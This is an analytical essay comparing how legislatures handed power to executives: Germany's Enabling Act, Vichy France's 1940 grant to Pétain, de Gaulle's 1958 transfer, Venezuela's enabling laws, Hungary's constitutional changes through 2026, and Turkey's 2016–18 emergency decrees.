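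On 22 March 1933, Hitler told the leader of the Centre Party that the President could dismiss him at any time. This was true, and the President was also supreme commander of the armed forces, which the Enabling Act did not mention. His office was therefore the most important remaining check on Hitler. On 1 August 1934, the day before President Hindenburg died, the cabinet passed a law merging the presidency with the chancellorship. Hitler became commander-in-chief, and soldiers now swore an oath to him personally.

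The expiry date outlasted the act's other limits, but only formally. The Reichstag, by then entirely Nazi, extended the act for four years in January 1937, and in January 1939 extended it again, to 10 May 1943. When that day came, Hitler ordered the government to go on using the powers, an extension Schneider compares to Baron Munchausen's tale of pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Hitler reserved the option of asking the Reichstag to confirm the extension later, but it never met again.

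### The act and its breaches

Arguably, the dictatorship depended more on breaches of the Enabling Act than on the act itself. Abolishing the Reichsrat and merging the offices of President and Chancellor both went against the text of Article 2, and Hitler had no authority under the act to extend it in 1943. A government that obeyed the act would have faced a President who commanded the army, and would have needed a new grant of power in 1937.

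The timing counts against this argument. In 1933 the cabinet brought the states into line and banned the other parties. It could defend both steps under the wording of the act, which protected the Reichstag and the Reichsrat but not the parties or the states. The clearest breaches of the act came later, when hardly anyone was left to object. Two of them had some legal cover, because in January 1934 the Reichstag, by then elected from a single list, had passed a law that let the government make new constitutional law. The breaches removed the last legal obstacles, but the act had already made it much easier to commit them.

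Historians have a similar dispute about the Fire Decree. Morsey calls the decree the real constitution of the Third Reich because it established the permanent state of emergency, while the Enabling Act supplied the formal legality that the new rulers wanted. Stibbe (2024), in *Ein Tag im März. Das Ermächtigungsgesetz und der Untergang der Weimarer Republik*, notes that historians often treat the decree as the turning point, but argues that the act mattered too because it let the regime keep an illusion of legal continuity.

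That illusion helped Hitler control the army and the civil service. Arnold Brecht, a senior official who had represented Prussia in the Reichsrat, believed that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup. Once the President had appointed Hitler and the Reichstag had passed the act, they saw no choice in their official roles but to obey. By Schneider's account, Hitler said in private in May 1942 that he had taken power legally to avoid difficulties with the army.

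## France, July 1940: constituent power given to Pétain

On 10 July 1940 the French parliament gave Marshal Philippe Pétain's government constituent power, the power to write a new constitution. This was more than the Reichstag had given away. The German act had protected three institutions, at least on paper, but the French act protected none, so Pétain could use it against the parliament that had just passed it.

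### Defeat and the choice of a new regime

Germany attacked on 10 May 1940 and defeated France in six weeks. The prime minister, Paul Reynaud, resigned on 16 June because his cabinet was divided over an armistice. President Albert Lebrun replaced him with Pétain, who was 84 and famous for the defence of Verdun in the First World War. Pétain's government signed an armistice on 22 June that left the northern half of the country under German occupation. His deputy, Pierre Laval, had twice been prime minister and now wanted an authoritarian regime aligned with Germany and Italy.

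The armistice did not require France to give Pétain constituent power. Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck argue in *Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy* that France could have appointed a caretaker government, and that Hitler mainly wanted a stable country that would keep paying for his war. They also doubt that many members of parliament misunderstood the bill. Laval told members at meetings that France would align itself with the totalitarian states, and newspapers were already describing a permanent change of regime.

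### The act and what Pétain did with it

The act is a single paragraph, which Masaryk University (2009) reprints with the later constitutional acts. It gave the government "all powers", under Pétain's authority and signature, to issue a new constitution "by one or several acts". The constitution had to guarantee the rights of work, family and fatherland. The nation was to ratify the constitution, which would create the assemblies that applied it.

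The government's first draft had left ratification to those new assemblies, which Pétain would have designed. In the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du Lundi 2 Juin 1958* (1958), the record of a debate, the deputy Jean-Louis Tixier-Vignancour recalls that a group of senators who were war veterans and some deputies called this a mockery and had ratification given to the nation instead. The change achieved little because the act set no date for ratification. Paul Ramadier, who had voted against the act, pointed out in the same debate that the new constitutional texts could take effect before anyone ratified them.

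Pétain issued his first constitutional acts on 11 July, the day after the vote. He declared himself head of the French State, and Lebrun had to leave office. The second act, translated in ibiblio's *Establishment of the Vichy Government, July 10, 1940*, gave Pétain full governmental power and made ministers answerable only to him. It also let him make laws in the Council of Ministers until the new assemblies had formed. Those assemblies depended on a constitution that only he could issue, so he decided how long this arrangement would last. Netboard's *Le régime de Vichy*, a teaching page, includes the clauses that let him appoint to military posts and put the armed forces at his disposal. Hitler became commander-in-chief only after Hindenburg's death, a little over sixteen months after his own enabling act.

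The third act kept the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies in existence until the new assemblies formed, but adjourned them until further notice. Pétain was still issuing constitutional acts in November 1942, and he never put a constitution to the nation.

The third act left the two chambers legally in existence, so their presidents, Jules Jeanneney and Édouard Herriot, kept their posts and protested in legal terms. Henning's *La résistance légale des présidents des chambres, Jules Jeanneney et Édouard Herriot* describes how both men had abstained on 10 July and felt betrayed two days later, when they read the first acts. Herriot wanted to resign, but Jeanneney persuaded him that this would only make the mistake of abstaining worse. Jeanneney argued that Senate committees could still meet. Both men refused to hand over records of secret sittings to a court that was trying former ministers,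 and gave in only when the court threatened to seize the records. They won slightly better conditions for some interned members. In August 1942 the regime dissolved their offices as well.

### The vote at Vichy

On the night of 4 July, the government called parliament to Vichy, a spa town in the unoccupied zone. Fewer than 300 members had arrived by 8 July, and they did not see a draft of the bill until 9 July. That day the two chambers voted separately to call a joint sitting, as the constitutional laws of 1875 required. They met as the National Assembly in the town's casino on 10 July.

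Of 847 members, 669 took part, with 569 voting for the act, 80 against and 20 abstaining. The missing members included prisoners of war, men still in the army and others stranded around the country. *The Eighty (Vichy France)* counts 27 absentees who had sailed from Bordeaux to Algiers on the liner Massilia in June, including the former prime minister Édouard Daladier and other opponents of an armistice. Most of the Communists had already lost their seats after the German-Soviet pact of 1939.

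Organized opposition was nearly impossible because the parties had collapsed. Senator Jean-Marie Froget wrote to his daughter on 9 July that there was no longer any party. The deputy Vincent Badie gathered 27 signatures for a declaration of attachment to democracy. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *10 juillet 1940, le jour où 10 médecins ont sauvé l'honneur*, the group was not allowed to speak in the debate.

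Members also had reason to be afraid. On 4 July General Maxime Weygand, the defence minister, said the country must be rid of the people who had brought it to this point. Laval and his supporters used the remark to suggest the army might stage a coup, and Laval spoke of labour camps. On the day of the vote, military police surrounded the casino, officially to protect it.

Others trusted Pétain, for opposite reasons. The historian Olivier Wieviorka, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin, says that some expected him to fool the Germans and prepare for revenge, while others expected him to accept defeat and secure France a place in the new Europe. Ermakoff adds that members had an incentive to vote as they expected their colleagues to. The majority included members of both the left and the right. e-lyco's *80 parlementaires qui ont dit NON à Pétain* (2020), a school publication, counts 286 from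 the left and centre-left among its 569 members, 237 from the right and centre-right, and 46 without a label.

A revision of the constitution needed an absolute majority of the members composing the National Assembly. There was a dispute over whether to count that majority against every seat, the members still in office or only those who voted, but the 569 yes votes were enough on any of these bases. They were 88 percent of the yes and no votes, 67 percent of the 847 members and 63 percent of the 907 members whom e-lyco counts at the start of 1940. The cancelled Communist seats probably explain most of the gap between the two totals.

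In Germany the exclusions had changed what the Catholic parties could achieve by voting no. In France the absent members' votes couldn't have defeated the measure, since supporters outnumbered all possible opponents. But the men on the Massilia might have led an opposition that the members at Vichy couldn't organize.

### Who voted no

Lacroix and colleagues studied why eighty members did not give in, and whether family history had anything to do with it, whereas most research on the vote tries to explain why so many did. They took the biographies of all 847 members from a parliamentary dictionary and their votes from the official gazette. They counted a member as belonging to a political dynasty if an older relative had held national or local office. They classed the dynasty as pro-democratic if its founder had opposed the monarchy or one of the two Napoleonic empires, or had belonged to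 a party that supported the Third Republic, the regime in place since 1870. Of the members, 66 came from pro-democratic dynasties, 60 from other dynasties and 721 from no dynasty.

Among members who took part on 10 July, 12 of the 57 from pro-democratic dynasties (21.1 percent) voted no, compared with 11.4 percent of those without a political family and 7.8 percent of those from other dynasties.

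The researchers then used a linear probability model, a regression that estimates how many percentage points each characteristic adds to a member's chance of voting no. They grouped abstentions with yes votes, but treating them differently didn't change the result. With no other characteristics in the model, members of pro-democratic dynasties were 9.6 points more likely to vote no than members without a political family. The gap grew to 15.1 points when the researchers controlled for age, education, occupation, war service, political orientation, Freemasonry, home region and several other factors. They found no statistically clear difference between members of other dynasties and members without a political family.

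The Corsican lawyers Paul Giacobbi and François Piétri illustrate the comparison. Both had entered politics in the early 1920s. Giacobbi, whose father had sat in parliament under the Third Republic, voted no and later joined the Resistance. Piétri, whose political forebears included two senators of the Second Empire, voted yes and became Vichy's ambassador in Madrid.

Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the gap. Members of pro-democratic dynasties were about as likely as others to hold a post under Vichy and no more likely to die in the war, so they apparently had no special reason to expect harm from the new regime. Service under Pétain in the First World War didn't explain the gap either. Members of these dynasties were also about 10 percentage points more likely to join the Resistance.

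Lacroix and colleagues suggest instead that these members had learned democratic values at home and that life in parliament weakened those values. The gap was smaller for members who had spoken often in the chamber and for those whose families had sat in parliament longest. It was larger for members whose dynasty's founder had belonged to a farmers' or workers' association. On this account, members with strong ties outside parliament found it easier to defy their colleagues.

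The evidence for this is weaker than for the gap itself. The results on speeches and on the family's years in parliament are only weakly significant, and the one on a member's own years in local government isn't significant. The main finding also rests on just 12 no votes. With all the controls included, the model can't clearly distinguish pro-democratic dynasties from the others, so some of the effect may come from having any political family. Because the data are observational, an unmeasured difference in upbringing or character could explain the result.

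Even if the estimate is correct, the effect of belonging to a pro-democratic dynasty was too small to change the result of the vote. If all 669 participants had voted no at the same rate as members of those dynasties, there would have been about 141 votes against. Political orientation made a bigger difference than family. Members of the left were 32 percentage points more likely to vote no than members of the right.

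### Whether parliament could pass the power on

The procedure on 10 July largely followed the rules, so critics attacked the content of the act. The jurist Julien Laferrière argued that the National Assembly could not transfer the power to revise the constitution that the constitutional laws had given it, even if the nation was to ratify the result. In his view, the act was therefore unconstitutional. A committee of jurists in Algiers, which René Cassin chaired for General Charles de Gaulle's wartime authorities, agreed. Those authorities generally barred members who had voted yes from standing for election again.

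De Gaulle's provisional government dealt with Vichy's laws in its *Ordonnance du 9 août 1944 relative au rétablissement de la légalité républicaine* (1944). The first article states that the Republic had never legally ceased to exist. The second declares void all constitutional acts, laws and regulations issued on the French mainland after 16 June 1940. Reynaud resigned that day, more than three weeks before the vote. The ordinance therefore went further than Laferrière's argument, which applied only to what parliament did on 10 July.

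In practice the ordinance was more cautious. An act lost its force only when the new government expressly declared it void. The ordinance did this at once for the act of 10 July, Pétain's constitutional acts, and the laws that discriminated against Jews, imposed forced labour for the enemy or set up special courts. Vichy's other laws and its administrative decisions stayed in force provisionally. People had lived under these rules for years, and the court in Tübingen that treated Nazi laws as customary law in 1947 faced the same difficulty. The ordinance also dissolved the Milice, Vichy's paramilitary force, and a list of similar groups.

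### The transfer of June 1958

In 1958 de Gaulle asked parliament for something that looked much like the act of 1940. Part of the army in Algeria had joined a revolt against the government in Paris, and the rebels had taken Corsica. On 1 June de Gaulle told the deputies that France might face civil war, and they approved him as prime minister that day. In the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du 1er juin 1958* (1958), an opposition speaker objects that rebels had demanded this government and that deputies had voted under pressure.

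On 2 June 1958 the National Assembly, now the name of the lower house alone, passed two bills. The first, passed by 322 to 232, let the government change laws by decree for six months, except those on civil liberties, trade union rights, criminal law and elections. The former minister Jules Moch asked whether the government could now declare a state of siege by decree, and a minister answered that this power remained with parliament. But the same day parliament renewed a 1956 law that allowed exceptional measures to restore order in Algeria.

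The second bill let the government draft a new constitution, and the deputies passed it by 350 to 163. That was 68 percent of the votes, more than the three-fifths the government needed to avoid a separate referendum on the bill itself. The draft had to follow five principles: all power would come from universal suffrage, the executive and legislature would be separate, the government would answer to parliament, the courts would be independent, and the constitution would organize relations with associated peoples overseas. The government had to consult the Council of State, the highest administrative court, and a committee made up mostly of members of parliament, and then put the draft to a referendum.

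The Assembly's committee wanted parliament to examine the draft first. De Gaulle refused and indicated that his government would end that night if the deputies insisted. They rejected the committee's proposal by 399 to 172.

Tixier-Vignancour had voted yes in 1940 and lost the right to stand for election because of it. In 1958 he told the deputies that the same man who had punished him for delegating constituent power was now asking him to do it again. Paul Coste-Floret answered that the two laws were different because parliament had transferred its power directly in 1940, whereas now it was using the existing amendment procedure to change the rules for the next amendment. But he conceded that this was still a delegation in fact, and said he could not vote for the text as it stood.

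### Which differences mattered

Coste-Floret's distinction seems too formal to have protected anyone by itself. A parliament willing to hand over constituent power in 1940 could simply have amended the amendment procedure first. But Laferrière, in a passage that Coste-Floret read out, had allowed this route only on the condition that the people ratify the new constitution before it took effect.

The timing of ratification was probably the most important difference between the 1940 and 1958 laws. Pétain's acts took effect at once, and the law set no date for the ratification it promised, so he could keep all his power by doing nothing. De Gaulle's government had to win a referendum before its constitution applied. If it had lost or never held one, the 1946 constitution would have stayed in force, and the decree powers would have expired after six months. Voters approved the new text, and it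 appeared in the official gazette on 5 October 1958 (Journal officiel's *Constitution* (1958) records that the government proposed it and the people adopted it).

The five principles, which were brief and left a good deal open, mattered less. The deputies voted down, by 336 to 196, an amendment guaranteeing a directly elected chamber after de Gaulle assured them that there would obviously be one, and he kept his word. The Communist deputy Robert Ballanger withdrew an amendment on electoral law because a minister said that no decree would change the electoral system, and withdrew another when Guy Mollet, also a minister, said that the government had no intention of putting electoral law into the constitution. But the new constitution let the government set the electoral system by ordinance during the transition, and it did so that October, before the first election.

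In both years members voted while fearing what the army might do, so that pressure does little to explain why the two cases ended differently. The character and aims of the two leaders probably explain a good deal. A duty to hold a referendum would not have forced Pétain to hold one, and a fair vote would have been hard to organize in a half-occupied country. But the duty would have given Jeanneney and Herriot a better legal argument that the constitution of 1875 was still in force and that Pétain had no right to adjourn the chambers.

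## Venezuela and Hungary: elected majorities that dismantle limits by law

Hugo Chávez won a free election in Venezuela in 1998, and Viktor Orbán won one in Hungary in 2010. Each soon had a majority large enough to change almost any law. Neither needed squads in the galleries to intimidate members, since most of those who voted for the transfers of power belonged to the leader's own party. Fear therefore explains much less here than in Italy, Germany or France.

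### Two names for the pattern

Corrales (2015), in *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela*, describes a government that uses, abuses and declines to use the law in order to strengthen the executive. It uses the law by passing statutes that give the president new powers. It abuses the law by applying it unevenly, as when officials fined independent newspapers and denied them foreign currency to buy paper, then relented if the editorial line changed. It declines to use the law by ignoring it, as when the governing party broke campaign spending limits without penalty. Corrales also observes that laws empowering the president often included clauses that benefited other groups, who then supported the whole law.

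In *Autocratic Legalism*, Scheppele (2018) adopts the phrase for elected leaders who use their mandates and legal change to serve an illiberal agenda, and she emphasizes the making of new law more than Corrales does. Landau (2013), in *Abusive Constitutionalism*, defines that term as the use of constitutional amendment or replacement to make a state less democratic. An ordinary statute can therefore be autocratic legalism, but it is abusive constitutionalism in Landau's original sense only if it changes the constitution. Hungary's new constitution fits both terms, while Venezuela's enabling laws fit only autocratic legalism.

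A coup breaks the legal order openly, as in Venezuela in April 2002, when officers removed Chávez for two days and the businessman they installed, Pedro Carmona, dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court by decree. Landau argues that would-be autocrats turned to constitutional change because coups had fallen out of favour. Their governments still hold elections but are harder to remove from office.

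These practices are harder to distinguish from ordinary hard politics. Lawyers call it constitutional hardball when a party follows the letter of the rules while defeating much of their purpose. In Scheppele's view, a hardball democrat becomes a legalistic autocrat by undermining the entrenched checks on executive power. But the same act can look like either. Orbán added judges to the Constitutional Court, giving his party control of it, but he also let individuals bring complaints there at the same time, so the court did need more judges.

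### Venezuela's enabling laws

Venezuela's 1961 constitution let Congress authorize the president to take extraordinary measures only in economic and financial matters. The 1999 constitution, which Chávez's supporters wrote, removed that restriction. Article 203 lets three-fifths of the members of the National Assembly delegate lawmaking to the president through an enabling law, which must state the delegation's purposes and end date. The article does not exclude any subject or limit how long the delegation can last.

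| Enabling law | President | Length | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Chávez | 6 months | Granted by the old Congress under the 1961 constitution |
| November 2000 | Chávez | 1 year | Led to 49 decree-laws, including laws on land and oil |
| February 2007 | Chávez | 18 months | Covered eleven areas, including security and defence |
| December 2010 | Chávez | 18 months | Followed severe floods |
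| November 2013 | Nicolás Maduro | 1 year | Covered the economy and corruption |
| March 2015 | Maduro | To 31 December 2015 | Followed new United States sanctions |

Together the six laws covered more than six of the seventeen years from 1999 to 2015. Chávez's opponents still controlled Congress in April 1999, when they passed the first law, which gave him decree power only over the economy. Corrales is therefore wrong to attribute all the laws he lists to legislatures that Chávez's movement dominated.

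The three-fifths requirement affected the timing of two later laws. In September 2010 the governing party won 98 of the Assembly's 165 seats, one short of the 99 needed to pass an enabling law. The outgoing Assembly had almost no opposition members because their parties had boycotted the 2005 election. In December, less than three weeks before the new members took their seats, it passed an enabling law that ran well into their term.

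Maduro, who succeeded Chávez in 2013, was one vote short of the ninety-nine he needed. María Mercedes Aranguren, a deputy elected on the government's side, had joined the opposition. In November 2013 the Assembly lifted her immunity over corruption allegations, and her substitute, Carlos Flores, took the seat. Flores cast the ninety-ninth vote a week later. Maduro's government needed to replace only one deputy, whereas Germany's had needed to keep more than a hundred members out of the Reichstag.

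### The decree-laws of July 2008

In December 2007 Venezuelans narrowly rejected a package of constitutional changes that would have let presidents seek re-election without limit, renamed the armed forces "Bolivarian" and made a popular militia part of them. The constitution barred resubmitting a rejected reform to the Assembly in the same term.

Chávez still had the enabling law of 2007. On 31 July 2008, the day it expired, he issued 26 decree-laws, and the full texts reached the public only some days later. One reorganized the armed forces, added "Bolivarian" to their name, and created a National Bolivarian Militia out of the existing reserve and a new territorial force. The militia answered directly to the president on operations and to the defence minister only on administration. Another decree-law let the president appoint regional authorities alongside the elected governors, which also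 resembled part of the rejected reform.

The government could argue that the militia decree was lawful. The enabling law covered defence, the president was already commander-in-chief, and the militia did not formally become a branch of the armed forces. But voters had just rejected much of this, and neither the Assembly nor the public debated the text before it took effect. The constitution lets 5 percent of voters demand a referendum to repeal a decree-law, but none took place.

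Chávez had already used the same enabling law to issue decree-laws on the police and the intelligence services. One created a national police force. Another, in May 2008, obliged people to cooperate with the intelligence agencies. After a public outcry, Chávez withdrew it within two weeks, without the Assembly's involvement.

Every enabling law expired on schedule under its sunset clause, which stopped the executive from making more decree-laws but left the existing ones in force. Removing those in Venezuela would have taken an independent legislature or court. Corrales cites a study that found that none of the Supreme Court's 45,474 rulings since 2005 had gone against the government.

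The opposition won the Assembly in December 2015. Maduro declared an economic emergency in January 2016, and the Assembly rejected the decree, as the constitution entitled it to do. The Supreme Court ruled that the decree was in force anyway. In 2017 Maduro summoned a constituent assembly, an elected body that was supposed to write a constitution. According to *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* (Dixon and Landau, 2021), it never produced one and instead spent more than three years passing laws and punishing opponents. In 2020 it passed a new armed forces law that made the militia a full component of the armed forces. Corrales, in *Venezuela's Autocratization, 1999-2021*, dates full authoritarianism from 2015, the year the government lost its legislative majority.

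### Hungary's two-thirds majority

In 2010, Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members could amend the constitution in one vote, without a referendum or a second vote after an election.

A rule from the 1990s also required four-fifths of the members of Hungary's parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution, so that no single bloc could write one alone. But repealing the rule took only a two-thirds vote, and the new majority repealed it in 2010. In April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44.

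Fidesz followed the required procedures but narrowed the opposition's part in them. Dixon and Landau point to its use of private members' bills, which avoided the consultation required for government bills. Scheppele describes rule changes that kept opposition members from speaking on the floor. The government also lowered the retirement age for judges. Because the oldest judges ran the courts, this opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies to new appointees. Orbán then gave his appointees longer terms, which would keep them in office even if Fidesz lost an election.

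### From an open-ended act to renewable emergencies

Hungary's Fundamental Law lets the government declare a "state of danger" and rule by decree during disasters. When the government declared one over the coronavirus on 11 March 2020, such decrees lapsed after fifteen days unless parliament authorized the government to extend them. On 30 March parliament voted 137 to 53 for an act that extended them until the state of danger ended, and the government decided when that would be.

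Parliament could withdraw the authorization at any time, but under the act the decrees no longer lapsed if parliament did nothing. The act also made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread falsehoods that hindered the response to the epidemic. The government meanwhile sent soldiers into more than a hundred companies it considered essential.

After criticism at home and abroad, parliament ended this arrangement in June 2020. A new state of danger began that November, and this time parliament authorized the decrees for 90 days, then repeatedly renewed the authorization. In May 2022 it amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger, and the government declared one the same day over the war in Ukraine. Under later rules, each extension could last up to 180 days and needed a two-thirds vote, which Orbán's majority could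 supply alone.

Hungary was under a state of danger from March 2020 to the end of 2025, except for a break of less than five months in 2020. The later, renewable powers attracted less attention than the act of March 2020 but lasted far longer. The renewal requirement could constrain the government only if some of the members of parliament voting on it might refuse. The government used its emergency decrees for matters not closely related to the pandemic or the war in Ukraine, including restrictions on teachers' strikes and special taxes on company profits.

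Scheppele wrote in 2018 that the new autocrats do not turn to emergencies first. Orbán fits this pattern, since he had governed with a supermajority for most of a decade before he declared a national emergency of this kind. He could probably have enacted many of his decrees as ordinary laws, so they mainly saved him time and debate.

### The amendment of July 2026

Scheppele had warned that voters would find it impossible to remove leaders like Orbán once those leaders had destroyed the checks on their power. In April 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán out after sixteen years, and Péter Magyar's centre-right Tisza party won a two-thirds majority of its own. But Orbán left behind many officials whose terms had years to run.

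One was the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. Hungary's president is largely ceremonial, but signs laws, can send bills to the Constitutional Court and is commander-in-chief of the armed forces. The court's president, Péter Polt, was another Orbán ally. Sulyok refused to resign, and on 13 July parliament passed the seventeenth amendment to the Fundamental Law by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026).

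Reports differ on how the amendment worked. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) describes a way to remove a president who refuses to promulgate a constitutional amendment. The Straits Times' *Hungary’s Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026) describes an amendment that itself ended President Sulyok's term, citing society's "serious loss of confidence" in him. The second description fits events better, because Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July and still lost his office.

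Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) reported that the president said he had no constitutional means of resisting an amendment that violated constitutional principles but that parliament had lawfully adopted. This was partly because Fidesz's majority had limited the Constitutional Court in 2013 to checking whether parliament followed the right procedure in passing an amendment. The Fundamental Law also had no eternity clause barring parliament from changing some principles.

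One argument for seeing the amendment as repair is that Magyar won the election after promising to remove Sulyok, whom he accused of failing to oppose Orbán's antidemocratic measures. The rest of the package also limits power. It restores the Constitutional Court's authority to review budget and tax laws, reduces the number of subjects that need a two-thirds majority, and bars members of parliament from serving more than twelve years. Magyar called the arrangement temporary and promised a new constitution, approved by referendum, with direct presidential elections. Dixon and Landau (2022) point out in *Healing Liberal Democracies* that countries erode and restore democracy through the same mechanisms, including constitutional amendment. If so, the use of an amendment cannot by itself count against Magyar.

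Sulyok objected that the amendment set a precedent for removing office holders in violation of the rule of law. Orbán wrote that after this nobody would be safe. Orbán is a less credible critic because his own government had done much the same to the man who replaced Sulyok, but that does not weaken the argument. On 11 August parliament elected András Baka president with 140 votes. Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026) reports that Baka had been president of the Supreme Court until judicial reforms under Orbán cut short his six-year term at the end of 2011. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that this had violated Baka's rights.

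The amendment shows that a fixed term gives little protection against a majority that can rewrite the constitution. One party replaced the commander-in-chief without needing opposition votes, with only 37 days between the vote against Sulyok and the day set for Baka to take office. None of the changes New Vision lists limits emergency decrees.

### Telling abuse from reform

Tushnet (2021), in *Review of Dixon and Landau’s Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, doubts that neutral criteria can separate abuse from what he calls an ambitious reform agenda. Suppose a party wins a large victory by promising to undo years of bad government. It has only a few years to show results, and its defeated rivals still control the courts and other bodies that can block it. It might try in good faith to restaff or bypass those bodies. If it follows the amendment rules, as Fidesz did, the procedure is little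 evidence of its motives. Tushnet concludes that critics call the party's constitutional changes abusive when they find its policies unacceptable.

His description fits Magyar in 2026 about as well as it fits Orbán in 2010, which is a problem for the concepts. Fidesz supporters called Magyar's government a tyranny, as Orbán's critics had called his an autocracy.

Dixon and Landau reply that observers have more to go on than their own politics. They define abuse by its effect on a "minimum core" of democracy: regular, free and fair elections between several parties, political rights for all citizens, and the checks needed to protect both. In the stronger sense of the term, which they mainly use, leaders must also intend the damage. The evidence they look for includes:

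- whether leaders supported a principle before it became useful to them, and whether they kept to it afterwards;
- whether they bypassed the usual debate and consultation without a good reason, such as an opposition that refused to take part;
- how a change interacts with others that the same government makes;
- whether working democracies elsewhere have similar rules. Many allow a president two terms, for instance, but almost none allows unlimited re-election.

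Dixon and Landau apply such tests to Venezuela's two constituent assemblies. Many Venezuelans wanted a new constitution in 1999, but Chávez's election rules gave his side over 90 percent of the seats for just over 60 percent of the votes, and the assembly then shut down or reorganized other institutions. Dixon and Landau consider the process ambivalent and the result antidemocratic. Tushnet blames the lopsided election result on an opposition boycott, and Dixon and Landau accept that this contributed. The 2017 assembly is easier to judge, since Maduro called it without a referendum, under distorted electoral rules and with little public support.

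Hungary's 2026 amendment has mixed results on these tests. A retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges is ordinary by international standards, though it also suits the government by removing Polt. Restoring the court's powers constrains the government that restored them, which is good evidence of intent. It is much harder to find other democracies that have ended a named president's term by constitutional amendment. The Fidesz boycott partly excuses the lack of cross-party agreement, but Tisza did not need that agreement and could have waited for the new constitution it was promising.

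The tests therefore partly answer Tushnet. They distinguish the clear cases without much reference to left or right, but Dixon and Landau accept that some changes will look abusive only in hindsight, so the tests are little help to a member of parliament who has to vote before the effects are known. That member can still ask whether a later, fairly elected majority could undo the change, and who would command the army and police in the meantime. The Venezuelan militia decree does badly on both questions. Hungary's amendment does better because the next parliament can reverse it, though only if the next winner also gets two-thirds.

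## Turkey, 2016 to 2018: emergency decrees that reorganized the army and police

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Officers bombed parliament, blocked roads and bridges, and seized a television station. Gurcan's *Tentative Transition* (2018), a study of relations between Turkey's army and government, puts the dead at 240 civilians and 104 plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied any part in it.

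Turkey's government declared its emergency in response to an armed attack on the state, whereas Hungary's had done so over a war in a neighbouring country. Over the next two years, Turkey's government issued 32 emergency decree-laws and used several to change who commanded the army and police.

### The rules on emergency decrees

Turkey still had a prime minister and cabinet in 2016. The cabinet normally needed an enabling law from parliament to issue decree-laws. Once parliament had approved a state of emergency, the cabinet, chaired by the president, could issue decree-laws without an enabling law on "matters necessitated by the state of emergency".

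The Venice Commission's *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676* (2016) describes the limits on this power. The government could restrict rights only as far as the situation required, and it could not restrict some rights at all. It also had to follow a 1983 law that listed the permitted emergency measures. The constitution's eternity clause protects the democratic republic and the rule of law, and the Commission thought it self-evident that the clause still applied in an emergency.

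The cabinet had to send each decree to parliament on the day of publication, and parliament's rules required a debate and decision within thirty days. A decree lapsed if the cabinet failed to submit it or parliament rejected it. But it stayed in force if parliament failed to vote, as Argentina's decrees of necessity and urgency do.

### Parliament's late review

The government declared the emergency on 20 July for ninety days. Parliament returned from its summer recess and approved it by 346 votes to 115, according to Yeni Şafak's *State of Emergency/Public Services Commission*. The declaration did not specify the danger or the measures to come. The government extended the emergency seven times, until 18 July 2018, according to OMCT's *Years of emergency decrees still impact rights and freedoms in Turkey*.

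Neither the speaker nor the president recalled parliament from recess to examine the decrees, although either could have. Members returned on 1 October and approved the first decree on 18 October, 87 days after it took effect. The government argued that the thirty-day limit for approving decrees began only when the recess ended. Even counting from 1 October, parliament was late with the two decrees that reorganized the forces, which it approved on 8 and 9 November.

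Parliament took longer to approve later decrees. It published only five approving laws in 2016 and most of the rest on 8 March 2018, as Ulgen-Adadag found in *L’état d’urgence et la Cour Constitutionnelle Turque*. This also delayed review by the Constitutional Court, which could examine a decree's contents once parliament had turned it into a statute.

| Decree | Published | Main changes to the forces and their liability | Became a statute |
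|---|---|---|---|
| 667 | July 2016 | Procedure for dismissals; immunity for officials | Law 6749, October 2016 |
| 668 | July 2016 | Gendarmerie and coast guard under the Interior Ministry; wider immunity | Law 6755, November 2016 |
| 669 | July 2016 | Army, navy and air force under the Defence Ministry; military schools closed | Law 6756, November 2016 |
| 694 | August 2017 | Intelligence agency under the president | Law 7078, March 2018 |
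| 696 | December 2017 | Immunity extended to civilians | Law 7079, March 2018 |

### Who commanded the forces

Before the coup attempt, the General Staff, the country's highest military command, controlled the army, navy and air force and answered to the prime minister. It also controlled the personnel policy, budget and training of the gendarmerie, a military police force responsible for about 80 percent of Turkey's territory. The government had planned to detach the gendarmerie, as Al-Monitor's *Turkey separating gendarmerie from Turkish army* (2014) reported, and a law of March 2015 began the transfer, but the General Staff kept these powers until July 2016.

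Decree 668, officially translated in the Venice Commission's *Emergency Decree Laws of July-September 2016 Nos. 667-674* (2016), completed the change. It let the Interior Ministry, which also ran the police, decide where to station gendarmerie units, appoint most of their officers, and temporarily move staff and weapons between the gendarmerie, the coast guard and the police. Some units would return to military command under martial law, mobilization or war, but the cabinet would choose which ones.

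Four days later, Decree 669 put the army, navy and air force commands under the Defence Ministry. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish gov’t introduces new decree law to overhaul army*, the decree also let the president and prime minister give orders directly to the force commanders, who had to obey at once without anyone else's approval. The chief of the General Staff could therefore no longer block an order by refusing to pass it on.

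The same decree gave ministers more say over officers' careers. The Supreme Military Council, which decides generals' promotions, went from twelve military members to four, while the number of civilian members rose to ten, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Decree 669 closed the military high schools, the war academies and the schools for non-commissioned officers. A new National Defence University took over military education, and the president chose its rector from three candidates proposed by the Defence Ministry. Cadets due to graduate that August received civilian diplomas but no commissions. Gurcan counts about 16,000 dismissed cadets. The government also moved 32 military hospitals to the Health Ministry, according to NoonPost's *A full decade* (2026), a review of the changes since the coup attempt.

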